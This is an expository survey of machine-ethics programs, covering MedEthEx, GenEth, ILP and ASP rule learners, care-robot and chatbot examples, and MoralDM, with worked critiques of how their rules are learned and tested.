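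People's answers to such stories may also not reveal how they would act. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets tested this in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). One group of participants believed that a machine was about to give an electric shock to five mice, and that they could divert it to a single mouse. The shock was fake. Another group only imagined the situation, and they were about twice as likely to let the five mice be shocked. People's answers to a set of hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did with the mice, but did predict some of what they thought and felt about the decision.

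The failure to predict behaviour may partly reflect the difference between the dilemmas, since one involves shocks to mice and the other involves people's deaths. This does not explain the gap between what people chose when they imagined the mice and what they chose when they faced them. Plunkett and Greene replied in 2019 that trolley dilemmas are mainly useful for studying how people think, not for predicting what they will do.

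The experiment matters for an ethics program only if somebody claims that the program will act as people do. It does not show which choice is right, and a program that predicted conduct perfectly would also reproduce people's wrongdoing. But the 2007 trolley paper measured success by agreement with popular verdicts, and the experiment limits what that agreement shows. A program that matches people's answers about trolleys may not match what they would do.

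### Letting outsiders write the variants

The egg problem suggests a better test, which is practical even for a small program. People who have read the story but not the program write variants of the story in ordinary English, along with the verdict they expect for each. Some variants should change the verdict and others should not, since reacting to an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the trolley, is as much a fault as ignoring a relevant one, such as who is on the track. The variants and expected verdicts have to be recorded before anybody runs the program, and the programmers have to finalize their ethical rules, domain axioms and vocabulary before they see the variants.

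A list for the bath might begin as follows. The last column assumes the longer bath program, with an added line that counts a wet floor as a harm.

| Variant | Expected effect on the case against leaving the tap on | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| The carer is wearing a hat | none | nothing |
| The bath has an overflow drain | removes it | two added lines |
| A tray catches the water | removes it | a rewritten effect |
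| The carer believed that the tap was off | disputable | predicates for belief, and an ethical rule that uses them |
| The carer left because another patient had fallen | disputable | new events, and a valuation comparing the two harms |

Next, someone other than the programmer has to translate each variant into facts, because the programmer knows which facts the ethical rules use. Ideally, two translators work separately without seeing those rules. If both describe the scene accurately but the program produces different verdicts from their descriptions, that counts against the program. The comparison also directly tests the claim that a world model can be free of ethics.

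In the first round, the translators may only add or change facts about the story. If those changes cannot express a variant, the testers record it as inexpressible and report it along with the wrong verdicts and the runs with no answer set. In the second round, the programmers may edit the rules. The testers count how many existing lines the programmers change, then rerun the earlier variants to see whether the edits broke any.

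Such a test would find weaknesses, but it would not give a failure rate, because outsiders trying to break a program pick harder cases than it would usually be given. To use the bound in the table above, the testers would have to draw cases at random from a defined pool, such as a year of incident reports from one ward. Sixty cases without a failure would then support a claim about the program's failure rate on that ward.

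The expected answers need checking as well, because a program that gives a different answer may be right. McCarthy wrote that a boat that holds three can take four missionaries and four cannibals across, but not five of each. In September 2003 he added a correction, because Joohyung Lee had shown that five of each can cross.

Lee could settle the matter by finding a sequence of crossings. Moral variants rarely have such a decisive test, and experts may disagree even about which theory a program contains. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the papers in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey by ethical theory, and after several rounds of discussion they still could not agree on four of them. For a moral variant, testers should collect expected verdicts from several people and publish how far they disagreed, so that a program does not fail for agreeing with only half of them.

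## Learning a medical-ethics principle from cases scored by ethicists

In every program so far, a person wrote the ethical rules and any ranking or weights that settled conflicts between them. A researcher can instead collect cases on which experts agree and have software find a rule that fits their verdicts. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) did this with MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers whose patients refuse treatment. They wanted to fill a gap in the theory of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed several duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, but left people to resolve conflicts between them by intuition.

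### How inductive logic programming finds a rule

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming (ILP), a form of machine learning that produces logical rules. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, illustrate it with four people, of whom only Alice is happy:

```
% background knowledge
lego_builder(alice).    lego_builder(bob).
estate_agent(claire).   estate_agent(dave).
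enjoys_lego(alice).     enjoys_lego(claire).

% positive example
happy(alice).

% negative examples: these should not follow
happy(bob).   happy(claire).   happy(dave).
```

The system searches for a hypothesis, meaning a set of rules that, together with the background knowledge, implies the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A top-down search starts with the rule that everybody is happy, which wrongly covers Bob, Claire and Dave. Requiring a happy person to be a lego builder excludes Claire and Dave, and requiring them to enjoy lego as well excludes Bob:

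```
happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).
```

The number of possible rules is infinite, so the user has to restrict the search with a language bias. Dyoub and colleagues explain that users often do this with mode declarations, which are templates for the conclusions and conditions that a rule may contain. *Normative design using inductive learning* (2011) gives an example in which three declarations allow rules about whether an animal flies. The possible conditions are being a bird and being a penguin, so the system could not learn a rule about wings from any data.

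The background knowledge limits the result in a similar way. If nobody had recorded who enjoys lego, Alice and Bob would have identical descriptions, and no rule could separate them.

### Four patients and three duties

MedEthEx covers one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, and the worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson and colleagues apply three duties from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (improving the patient's life) and respect for autonomy.

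Each act gets a score for each duty, from -2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. Trying again always scores -1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the health worker believes that the decision is fully autonomous, and +1 otherwise. These are the four training cases, with the scores in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy:

| Case | Try again | Accept | Right act |
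|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A patient with a probably fatal infection refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, -1 | -2, -2, +2 | accept |
| 2. A patient with a virus refuses medication that would only ease some symptoms, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | 0, +1, -1 | 0, -1, +1 | accept |
| 3. A patient refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, -1 | -1, -1, +1 | try again |
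| 4. A patient refuses safe surgery on a large facial growth, and the doctor blames depression | 0, +2, -1 | 0, -2, +1 | try again |

The program learns from the differences between the two acts' scores. In case 1, subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting gives -4, -4 and 3, which is a positive example. Swapping the acts gives 4, 4 and -3, which is a negative example, so the four expert verdicts provide eight examples.

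The program learns when one act "supersedes" another, meaning that it is ethically preferable. In the published definition, Δ is the first act's score minus the second's, ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or":

```
  Δnonmaleficence ≥ -4  ∧  Δbeneficence ≥ -4  ∧  Δautonomy ≥ 3
∨
  Δnonmaleficence ≥ -1  ∧  Δbeneficence ≥ -3  ∧  Δautonomy ≥ -1
∨
  Δnonmaleficence ≥ 1   ∧  Δbeneficence ≥ -4  ∧  Δautonomy ≥ -2
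∨
  Δnonmaleficence ≥ -4  ∧  Δbeneficence ≥ 3   ∧  Δautonomy ≥ -2
```

An act is preferable if it satisfies any of the four lines. No difference can be below -4, so "≥ -4" is always satisfied. Anderson and colleagues translate the result into English as the principle that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would violate nonmaleficence at all or severely violate beneficence.

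### Lowering one score by one step

In case 1, accepting the refusal satisfies the first line because the difference in autonomy is 3. Suppose the autonomy score for accepting drops from +2 to +1 and everything else stays the same. The differences in favour of accepting are now -4, -4 and 2, which satisfy no line. The differences in favour of trying again are 4, 4 and -2, which satisfy the third line, so the health worker should now try again.

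This step corresponds to a disputable question about the patient. Anderson and colleagues count a decision as fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation well enough and is free enough of outside pressure and of internal constraints, such as pain or irrational fears. A health worker who suspects that the patient's congregation is pressing him to refuse might score his autonomy +1, but the learned principle doesn't help with that judgement.

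The dilemma has 18 possible cases, which combine three levels of harm, three of lost benefit and two of autonomy. The principle accepts a fully autonomous refusal in all nine such cases, however severe the harm. Scoring autonomy +2 is therefore almost the same as giving the verdict, much as with `i_kill` in the 2007 trolley program.

Medical ethics supports this result for refusals. According to the textbook *Bioethics*, a patient's autonomous refusal of treatment takes priority over the patient's welfare, but this does not extend to choosing a treatment, and patients have no right to a harmful one. Anderson and colleagues planned to test whether their principle works in other dilemmas that involve the same three duties. If a request for a harmful drug were scored the same way, with +2 for complying with a fully autonomous wish and -1 for resisting it, the doctor should prescribe the drug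 under the first line of the principle.

### How much four verdicts determine

The learned principle gives the right answer in the 14 cases that the team did not use for training. There are only 18 cases as scored, so the check covers all of them. However, the answers were not independent of the training data, because Anderson and colleagues took the right acts from the intuitions of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and of their project's ethicist, whose views they describe as reflecting a general consensus.

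They also claim that the principle supports Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good. The four training verdicts alone do not favour that view, because they fit equally well with a rule that treats harm and benefit alike. Under that rule, the health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if the differences in nonmaleficence and beneficence add up to at least 4. The two rules give different verdicts in only one of the 18 cases, in which accepting the refusal would cause some harm but no loss of benefit. In that case, the health worker should challenge the refusal under the learned principle but accept it under the alternative.

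Anderson and colleagues explain that the program learned the first rule because their implementation favours lines that restrict as few duties as possible. The verdict they accepted for the disputed case agrees with that rule. So the evidence that harm matters more comes from this one further human judgement, which the program's bias towards simple lines happened to match.

The scale of the scores also matters. Anderson and colleagues chose ILP partly because fixed weights cannot capture how the duties interact. Suppose nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy have positive weights *n*, *b* and *a*. In case 3, trying again is right only if 2*n* + 2*b* > 2*a*, so *a* must be smaller than *n* + *b*. In case 1, accepting is right only if 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*, so *a* must be larger than *n* + *b*, and no weights can satisfy both conditions.

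However, weights of 2, 1 and 1.5 would give the right act in all 18 cases if accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +8 instead of +2. The conflict between the weights comes from the assumption that full autonomy is only one step above partial autonomy. ILP has an advantage here because the learned thresholds work without anyone deciding how big that step is.

Outside the 18 cases, the principle can give contradictory results. In all 18, the two acts have opposite scores for harm, but a health worker might think that accepting a refusal would lead to some harm and doubt that trying again would prevent it. In case 2, this judgment would lower the nonmaleficence score for accepting from 0 to -1 and leave the score for trying again at 0. Accepting would then satisfy the second line and trying again the third, so each act would be preferable to the other under the principle.

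Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the space covered by the second line is "somewhat speculative". The program treats untested cases in that space as positive until somebody supplies a counterexample, and then revises the line. This is a reasonable way to learn, but it depends on people finding the counterexamples.

### Letting the list of duties grow

The three duties and the range of scores in MedEthEx were fixed before the learning began. Its successor, GenEth, builds both in a dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist enters a case, names its ethically relevant features, scores them for each act and says which act is right (Anderson and Anderson 2014, *GenEth*). The program then infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to add a feature or use a wider range of scores to distinguish them.

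Their main example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the car should not interfere. In the second, the driver drifts in and out of the lane for no apparent reason, and the car should take over. These are the differences in favour of the right act:

| Case | Preventing collision | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy |
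|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoiding an object | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2. Drifting | 0 | 2 | -2 |

GenEth starts with the rule that any act is preferable to any other, then raises the minimum differences until the rule excludes every negative example. After the first case, the rule requires only an autonomy difference of at least -1. The second case breaks this rule because taking over has an autonomy difference of -2. GenEth therefore adds to the existing line a requirement that the lane-keeping difference be at least -1, and creates a second line that applies if the lane-keeping difference is at least 1. Together, the two lines cover both right acts and exclude both wrong ones.

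After six cases, the principle has five duties and five lines. In one case, a driver speeds to take a passenger to a hospital, which is set as the GPS destination. The ethicist judged that the car should not intervene, and the scores count the driver as preventing harm. If the passenger were a nurse late for a shift, a scorer would presumably enter 0 for harm on both acts, and under the same principle the car would take over. The GPS destination is the same in both situations, so someone has to supply knowledge about the passenger before the principle applies.

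Learning replaces the hand-written ranking of duties, which is an improvement over a program whose author picks the weights, but people still choose or approve the duties, score the acts and give the verdicts. Choosing the duties remains difficult in later work. In their work on METHAD, a machine-learning adviser for medical ethics, Meier, Hein and colleagues discuss why it is hard to choose a moral theory to base it on.

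The MedEthEx interface asks users questions about the patient and converts their answers into integer scores, so users do not have to pick the integers themselves. Its designers wrote the questions and the conversion by hand, using knowledge from ethicists. The interface therefore contains some of the same commonsense and moral knowledge that other programs store as facts and valuations.

### The Ethical Turing Test

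To evaluate the principles from GenEth, Anderson and Anderson compared its answers with those of five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project. They call this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by comparing it with a person. The ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. (The paper's wording suggests 28 questions per domain, but its total of 140 answers from five people implies 28 overall.)

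The ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of the 140 answers, or 88%. The project's own ethicist agreed every time. Without that person's answers, the rate is 95 out of 112, or 85%. A majority agreed with the system on all 28 questions, and all five agreed with it on 17.

About 60% of the questions were training cases. In the driving domain, six of the eight questions were the cases GenEth had learned its principle from. Agreement on those questions is weak evidence that the principle generalizes, but the four outside ethicists' answers help show whether other experts share the verdicts used for training.

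Anderson and Anderson expect that they could raise the rate of agreement by rewording the questions to reflect the ethical features more clearly. That would make sense for testing the learned ranking alone. It would also make the test easier, because if a question states how autonomous a patient's decision is, the ethicist no longer has to judge that.

### Cases on which ethicists disagree

Anderson and Anderson defend expert agreement as the right source for the features and verdicts. They argue that ethicists agree about many particular cases, and that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. They think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

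This is a sensible restriction, but GenEth does not enforce it. Its principle does not record whether experts agree about a case, and it answered all 28 test questions, including the 11 on which the ethicists were divided. Anderson and Anderson treat the majorities as evidence of consensus, but a stricter reading of their rule would have kept the machine from deciding those 11. As a partial remedy, they suggest attaching a degree of certainty to each line of the principle, based on how many experts agreed with the cases behind it.

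The most contested domain was reconsidering refused treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx addressed in 2006. Anderson and Anderson respond that this domain is ethically sensitive and that people are less likely to expect a machine to work in it. In the earlier paper, Anderson and colleagues chose biomedical ethics partly because its experts agree more than experts in other areas of applied ethics. They also proposed an adviser that hands difficult decisions back to a human user, which would help if the system could recognize which decisions are difficult.

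People can also disagree about the scores rather than the principle. The Hastings Center's *Balancing a Patient's Autonomy Against Misinformation* presents Ms. J, an unvaccinated woman with Covid pneumonia who did her own research and treated herself with vitamins at home before going to the hospital. A patient like her might refuse a ventilator because of what she had read.

Training case 2 suggests an autonomy score of +1, because the patient in that case also relied on false information. Under the principle, the doctor should then try again. But if this patient's distrust of medicine were a conviction that had guided her for decades, an ethicist might compare her to the religious patient in case 1 and give +2, and the doctor should then accept her refusal.

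Two ethicists could therefore agree on the facts, the duties and the learned principle, and still get opposite verdicts from the program. Comparing their scores would at least show that they disagree about the patient's autonomy, and Anderson and Anderson claim that exposing such disagreements is one benefit of their approach. To settle the disagreement, the ethicists would need an account of when a false belief makes a refusal less autonomous, and neither system learns one.

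## Learning a chatbot's ethical rules from labelled conversations

The ethicists who trained MedEthEx and GenEth had to score every act on every duty. In *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines* (2019), Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi doubt that anyone can rate the importance of a duty on a scale from -2 to 2. They propose a learner that needs no scores. It receives facts about a case and one label, ethical or unethical, and searches for a rule that connects the facts to the label.

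Dyoub and colleagues apply their work to customer service, first to evaluate employees and eventually to guide chatbots. Companies' codes of conduct for this work are vague. Under one code, all correspondence should be "easy to understand, professional and accurate", but the code doesn't define any of these terms. Dyoub and colleagues argue that experts cannot write detailed rules for every situation in advance, so a program should learn them from conversations that someone has already judged.

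### From a sales pitch to a rule

In their main example, a customer asks about a product and the employee praises it as environmentally friendly, which is irrelevant in this case. Dyoub and colleagues judge the answer unethical because it uses an irrelevant but sensitive slogan to attract the customer, which violates the duty of honesty. In ASP, with some names tidied, the case looks like this:

```
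% the conversation
ask(customer, infoabout(product_x)).
answer(environmentally_friendly).

% what the trainer adds about the answer
sensitive_slogan(environmentally_friendly).
not_relevant(environmentally_friendly).

% the label
unethical(environmentally_friendly).
```

The background knowledge has similar facts about four more answers. `xxx` and `yyy` are also irrelevant slogans and are labelled "unethical". `zzz` and `eee` are relevant, are not slogans, and are labelled "not unethical". That makes three positive and two negative examples, and only one of the five stands for an actual sentence.

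The mode declarations set the language bias. In the lines below, `modeh` gives the permitted conclusion, `modeb` gives the permitted conditions, and `+answer` marks where a variable standing for an answer goes.

```
modeh unethical(+answer).
modeb sensitive_slogan(+answer).
modeb not_sensitive_slogan(+answer).
modeb relevant(+answer).
modeb not_relevant(+answer).
```

The learner, XHAIL, works in three steps. It first finds conclusions that would account for the positive labels, here that three particular answers are unethical. For each of them, it collects every permitted condition that is true of that answer, and puts a variable in place of the answer's name. It then deletes as many conditions as it can while still fitting all the examples. This is the published result:

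```
unethical(V) :- sensitive_slogan(V), not_relevant(V), answer(V).
```

XHAIL took 1.7 seconds on a laptop. Dyoub and colleagues did not test the rule on new conversations and listed a trial in a real chat as future work.

They value ILP because people can read what it learns, and this does help catch mistakes. Another rule in the same paper is meant to stop employees from telling one client about another without authorization. As printed, it forbids telling Ann about her own account if Ben isn't authorized to hear about it. Somebody probably mixed up two variables when preparing the article.

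### What the five examples leave open

The published rule has two conditions, but either one would fit the five examples alone. Every unethical answer is both a slogan and irrelevant, and every acceptable answer is neither. The last two rows of this table are additions that would separate the two conditions:

| Answer | Sensitive slogan | Relevant | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Environmentally friendly", `xxx`, `yyy` | yes | no | unethical |
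| `zzz`, `eee` | no | yes | not unethical |
| The same slogan, to a customer who asked about the environment | yes | yes | not unethical |
| A remark about the weather | no | no | not unethical |

Since XHAIL deletes as many conditions as it can, it should have dropped one of the two conditions. Dyoub and colleagues describe the selection as minimal, so the actual run may have used a setting or an example that the article omits. The two-condition rule is the sensible one, but the printed examples give no reason to prefer it.

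### Removing a predicate

Suppose that nobody had thought of sensitive slogans, so the mode declarations mention only relevance. From the five published examples, the learner would return an overbroad rule:

```
unethical(V) :- not_relevant(V), answer(V).
```

This rule fits every label, but it also classes a chatbot's remark about the weather as unethical. If the trainer adds the weather remark as an acceptable answer, no permitted rule fits all the examples, because the remark and the slogan have the same description but opposite labels. The learner cannot single out either one by name, because the mode declarations allow only a variable where the name would go. A learner that tolerates errors would still return a result, but it would get at least one example wrong.

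When the system finds no rule, the trainer at least knows that something is missing, but they discover the problem with the overbroad rule only by thinking of a case that the vocabulary cannot describe.

One of the published rules has this kind of gap. In another example, an employee tells a customer that a competitor uses substandard materials. Dyoub and colleagues consider this unprofessional and unethical even if it is true, and XHAIL learns a rule against giving bad information about a competitor. But if the product were a child's car seat and the materials made it dangerous, many people would think the employee ought to warn the customer. The rule has no condition about danger, so it forbids this warning too. More labelled conversations would not help unless somebody also recorded which products are dangerous and allowed the learner to use that fact.

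### Could the learner invent the missing predicate?

One reply is predicate invention, in which an ILP system creates a new predicate and defines it using existing ones. Given `mother` and `father`, a system might invent a predicate that covers both, which a person would call `parent`, and use it to write shorter rules about grandparents. In an ethics program, the same technique might combine several conditions into something like "misleading claim".

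But a predicate defined this way cannot distinguish cases that the given facts describe identically. If the program records only that the slogan and the weather remark are irrelevant answers, any definition built from relevance is true of both or of neither. A more permissive system could invent a property and assign it to the slogan but not to the remark. That would fit the labels, but the system could not determine whether the next answer had the property unless the property were connected with some other recorded fact.

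Predicate invention seems to have played little or no part in machine ethics so far. The published rules of MedEthEx, GenEth and the customer-service learner use only features that people supplied or approved. Asking the ethicist for a new feature, as GenEth does, is more practical, but a person then has to notice what the description left out.

### What learning in ASP adds

Learners that produce ASP rules can use "not", so they can learn exceptions. Law, Russo and Broda, in *Logic-based Learning of Answer Set Programs*, give a task whose solution is the textbook exception for penguins:

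```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
```

A chatbot could learn an exception to confidentiality in the same way, such as being allowed to disclose a client's address to an ambulance crew. The language bias would have to include a predicate for emergencies, just as the task about birds includes one for penguins.

XHAIL also cannot learn constraints, which are rules that only discard answer sets. It looks for rules under which at least one answer set agrees with all the examples. Law and colleagues show that such a system never needs a constraint, because any hypothesis that fits the examples with a constraint still fits, and is shorter, without it. XHAIL therefore could not have learned the line in the 2015 trolley program that discards any history containing an impermissible act.

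Law and colleagues developed ILASP, a family of algorithms that can learn constraints. Its examples are partial descriptions of answer sets instead of single statements. Each positive example must match at least one answer set, and a negative example must match none. For the trolley story, a trainer could give the history in which the agent pushes the onlooker as a negative example, and ILASP could learn a constraint that excludes it.

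ILASP can also learn priorities from comparisons. In the tutorial's example, a traveller ranks four journeys made up of bus rides and walks. From those rankings, ILASP could learn that the traveller first avoids walking through dangerous areas, then takes as few buses as possible, and then walks as little as possible. Each comparison can include its own context, so a preference may reverse when it rains. An ethics program could learn a ranking of duties this way instead of using weights its author chose. The traveller example still needs a crime rating and a distance for each leg of each journey, and an ethics program would need similar facts about harms and benefits.

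### The cost of searching and labelling

The search grows quickly with the vocabulary. In the slogan example, the learner can include or omit each of four conditions, which gives 16 combinations. With twenty conditions there are more than a million, and the learner may also need several rules at once. XHAIL narrows the search by considering only conditions that are true of the positive examples, but Dyoub and colleagues acknowledge that it scales poorly. When they gave it three kinds of case together instead of one, its final step took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.055. XHAIL also has to relearn from the full set of examples whenever a trainer adds a case.

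The first two versions of ILASP also scale poorly with the number of examples. A later version starts with a small set and adds another example only if the current rules get it wrong, which saves time when many examples are alike.

Labelling takes time as well, because each conversation needs a verdict and a set of facts. It also matters who gives the verdict, since a customer and a sales manager may well judge the same sales pitch differently. Dyoub and colleagues want competent judges or a consensus of ethicists to determine the rules, while Lisi's *Learning Domain Ethical Principles from Interactions with Users* (2022) describes learning from the people who use a dialogue system.

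### Learning one conversation at a time

In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) switched to ILED to avoid relearning rules from scratch. ILED is derived from XHAIL and revises its rules as new examples arrive. They illustrated it with six labelled answers from a chatbot that sells products.

The first answer advertises a product, without evidence, as a healthy way to lose weight, and the trainer labels it unethical. ILED's first rule is that every answer is unethical. The second answer is acceptable and has supporting evidence, so ILED narrows the rule to answers without such evidence. The third and fourth answers both exploit the customer's emotions, but only the third also spreads a false belief. The trainer labels only the third unethical, and ILED adds a rule against spreading false beliefs.

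The facts mention evidence for the first two answers but not for the next three, and the example doesn't specify whether this omission means a lack of evidence. If it does, the rule about evidence wrongly classifies the fourth and fifth answers as unethical, although the trainer accepted them. If it doesn't, the rule failed to cover the unethical third answer, yet the published table shows that ILED left the rule unchanged at that point. Someone would have to settle this before a chatbot could use the rules.

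In a later version, described in *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021), the agent learns a new rule when it has no suitable rule for a case. This saves effort, but an overbroad rule could prevent the agent from learning a better one. For example, a rule against all irrelevant answers would already cover the remark about the weather, so the agent would not learn a new rule from it.

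### A care home, a troubled teenager and a car

Later systems obtain their labels in different ways. The table compares how much data each one used and how its authors checked the ethical rules:

| System | Source of the labels | Examples | Check on the ethical rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care robot, 2022 | a human teacher | six for each of two rules | one further story |
| Chatbot for teenagers, 2024 | people who suggest replies | one sentence with conflicting suggestions | comparison with Asimov's laws |
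| Simulated car, 2023 | the behaviour of a trained agent | about 4,000 | 1,000 random scenarios |

#### The care robot

Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022), in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, use XHAIL to teach Hal, an imaginary robot in a home for old people. A resident named Carla asks Hal to take insulin for her from another resident, Dave. Hal consults its teacher, Robin, who asks whether Dave is diabetic, since taking his insulin could then harm him. From six labelled examples, Hal learns this rule, shown here with simpler names:

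```
unethical(take_insulin_from, P, T) :-
    not notdiabetic(P, T), person(P), time(T).
```

The double negative makes taking insulin unethical unless the program can derive that the person it is taken from is not diabetic at that time. If Dave's status is unknown, the rule therefore forbids taking his insulin, which is a sensible precaution here. But the vocabulary does not include how urgently Carla needs insulin, so the prohibition holds even if taking it would save her life. It also does not include Dave's consent, so if he is not diabetic, the rule gives no reason against taking his insulin without asking.

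The second rule forbids helping a resident who is positive for Covid-19 to go out. Dyoub and colleagues describe Sara, who tested positive two days ago and wants to go to the gym. Hal concludes that helping her would be unethical. However, the learned rule applies only if the positive result and the outing have the same time, and the printed program has no line that carries a positive result forward to later times.

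The event calculus rule that fluents persist would supply the missing step for Sara, but it would conflict with the training data. One resident is positive at time 2 and goes out at time 3, and the teacher accepts this. If the infection persisted, the learned rule would forbid the outing. The resident may have recovered in between, but no fact records it.

#### The chatbot for teenagers

*Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts* (Wang, Li and Bao, 2024) describes a chatbot to which a teenager writes that they are sad and want to die. People suggest different replies, and some maliciously suggest encouraging the teenager to die. The rule learner ILED cannot handle such contradictory labels, so Wang and colleagues score each candidate rule by the number of examples it covers minus the number that conflict with it. They keep the highest-scoring rule,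 which is to restrain anyone who wants to die. They point out that this rule agrees with Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not let a human come to harm.

This method follows the majority. If two people suggest restraint and one suggests encouragement, restraint scores 2 - 1 = 1 and encouragement scores 1 - 2 = -1. If two of the three are malicious and suggest encouragement, the scores are reversed and the program keeps the rule to encourage the teenager. The authors use Asimov's laws to judge the result but not to compute the scores, so the safeguard is their own moral judgement.

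Wang and colleagues also report larger tests on data unrelated to ethics. In one, they deliberately made some labels inconsistent in a set of 1,000 examples of people's activities on video. On held-out examples, the learner's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93 with 0.1% inconsistent labels and 0.66 with 1%. These results support the method as a way to handle noise, but they are not evidence about moral disagreement, where the minority label may be the right one.

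#### The simulated car

Veronese, Meli and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, start with a simulated car that has learned to drive by trial and error. Its rewards put pedestrians' safety above passengers' safety and reaching the destination. They record what the car does and use ILASP to find rules that explain it. From about 300 candidate rules, ILASP selects three that cover about 70% of the examples. One rule is that the car moves fast towards the goal if the goal is more than one step away and any pedestrian in that direction is more than two steps away.

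The team then used the three rules to drive the car, which moved slowly by default when no rule applied. Over 1,000 random scenarios, the car hit an average of 0.07 pedestrians per run, about the same as the original agent's 0.077. But it also hit 0.33 obstacles per run, while the original agent hit none. The default apparently accounts for 79% of those collisions, which still leaves about 0.07 per run. The examples record where the obstacles are, but none of the three rules mentions them. The rules therefore give a readable summary of how the original agent behaves around pedestrians, but omit something it had learned about protecting passengers.

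#### The case for learning from experience in 2026

Dyoub, Lisi and colleagues still favour learning from particular situations in *Towards practical ethics for AI*, a review published in the journal *Intelligenza Artificiale* in February 2026. They suggest that moral norms "could perhaps emerge from experience" and change over time, and they propose a modular framework for deriving practical rules, which they illustrate with medical cases. Their caution is appropriate, given how few cases their earlier systems learned from. The same month, Dyoub and Lisi extended a different approach in *fEDM+* (2026), which combines ethical decision rules with a risk assessment in fuzzy logic, where statements can be true to a degree.

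### Moral rules, facts and causes

An ethics program needs moral rules, the facts of a case, and commonsense knowledge of what acts cause. All of these systems learn rules for judging or choosing acts, but none learns the facts or the causal knowledge. A trainer enters the facts about the slogan, a language parser extracts the teenager's mood from a sentence, and the researchers define the features that describe the road.

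In the insulin story, Robin is the one who knows that losing insulin harms a diabetic. Hal learns only that a missing medical fact goes with the label "unethical". If Carla next asked for somebody's asthma inhaler, Hal would need a new set of labelled cases. A program with the following axiom and a general rule against causing harm could derive the verdict about insulin, and would need only another axiom for the inhaler:

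```
effect(take_insulin(P), harmed(P)) :- diabetic(P).
```

ILP can learn axioms of this kind. Law and colleagues describe ILED as a system for learning event calculus theories, and researchers have used several ILP systems to learn rules from video for when two people start and stop meeting. One such rule might be that a meeting starts when one person walks up to another who is standing still. Wang and colleagues' own learner reached an F1 score of 0.85 on this task. So the software that Dyoub and colleagues used for their chatbot could have learned what events cause, but they gave it only labels marking which answers are unethical.

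Learning about insulin would be harder than learning about meetings, because the effects are less visible and researchers may not take insulin from diabetics to collect examples. A hospital's records might contain enough accidents to learn from. Each example would need to record only what happened to the patient, without a moral label. The mode declarations would still have to include insulin, diabetes and whatever the author counts as harm.

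## Translating a story into facts for a fixed set of rules

In most systems so far, the people who wrote the facts also knew which verdict they wanted. The test proposed earlier for the bath story avoids this by having outsiders who have not seen the ethical rules translate the story into facts. Software can also do the translation.

### MoralDM and tailorability

An early attempt was MoralDM, a program that models how people answer moral dilemmas. In *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) use the term "tailorability" for the problem that researchers may choose a representation because it makes a particular example work, instead of following a uniform convention with its own justification.

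To reduce it, the team used a language program called EA NLU to turn dilemmas from psychology experiments into logical facts. Several other projects also used EA NLU. The program drew on ResearchCyc, a version of the CYC knowledge base, so the team did not have to invent new predicates for each dilemma.

The translation was only partly automatic. A person first had to rewrite each dilemma in simplified English, because no software of the time could handle unrestricted text. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) add in *MoralDM*, a companion paper, that experimenters could select among options the program presented. At both steps, people who had access to the published answers could use their own judgement.

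In one dilemma, a food convoy is on its way to a refugee camp. Sending it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Most participants would not divert it. EA NLU converted the simplified text into facts in which the order to divert causes 1,000 people to be saved and 100 to die. It also inferred that the agent had the option of doing nothing, and represented this option as causing the deaths in the second camp. Many philosophers would object to the word "causing" here, since they distinguish killing people from letting them die.

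MoralDM then adds up the lives at stake, which gives 900 for diverting the convoy and -900 for doing nothing. If the totals count as close and one option violates a "sacred value", one that people refuse to trade off, the program chooses the other option. Otherwise it chooses the option with the higher total. Here it treats the totals as close and leaves the convoy alone, as most people did.

The printed formula gives a different result. It treats two totals as close only if their difference is no greater than the larger of their absolute values, and 900 and -900 differ by 1,800. A program that followed this formula would divert the convoy, so the working version must have compared the totals differently. Researchers can tailor such a threshold as easily as they can tailor a fact, and language software does not prevent this.

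EA NLU translated the eight dilemmas in the main paper's first experiment, and MoralDM matched people's answers on all of them. But the paper also reports that people chose the option with the lower total in all eight, so a one-line program that always picked that option would have done equally well.

In a second experiment, MoralDM matched people on 11 of 12 dilemmas, but EA NLU could not translate eight of them, so the team encoded those by hand. The companion paper reports 15 matches on 16 different dilemmas across two studies. The software therefore seems to have translated about half of the 16, and nothing prevented the team from tailoring the encodings of the rest.

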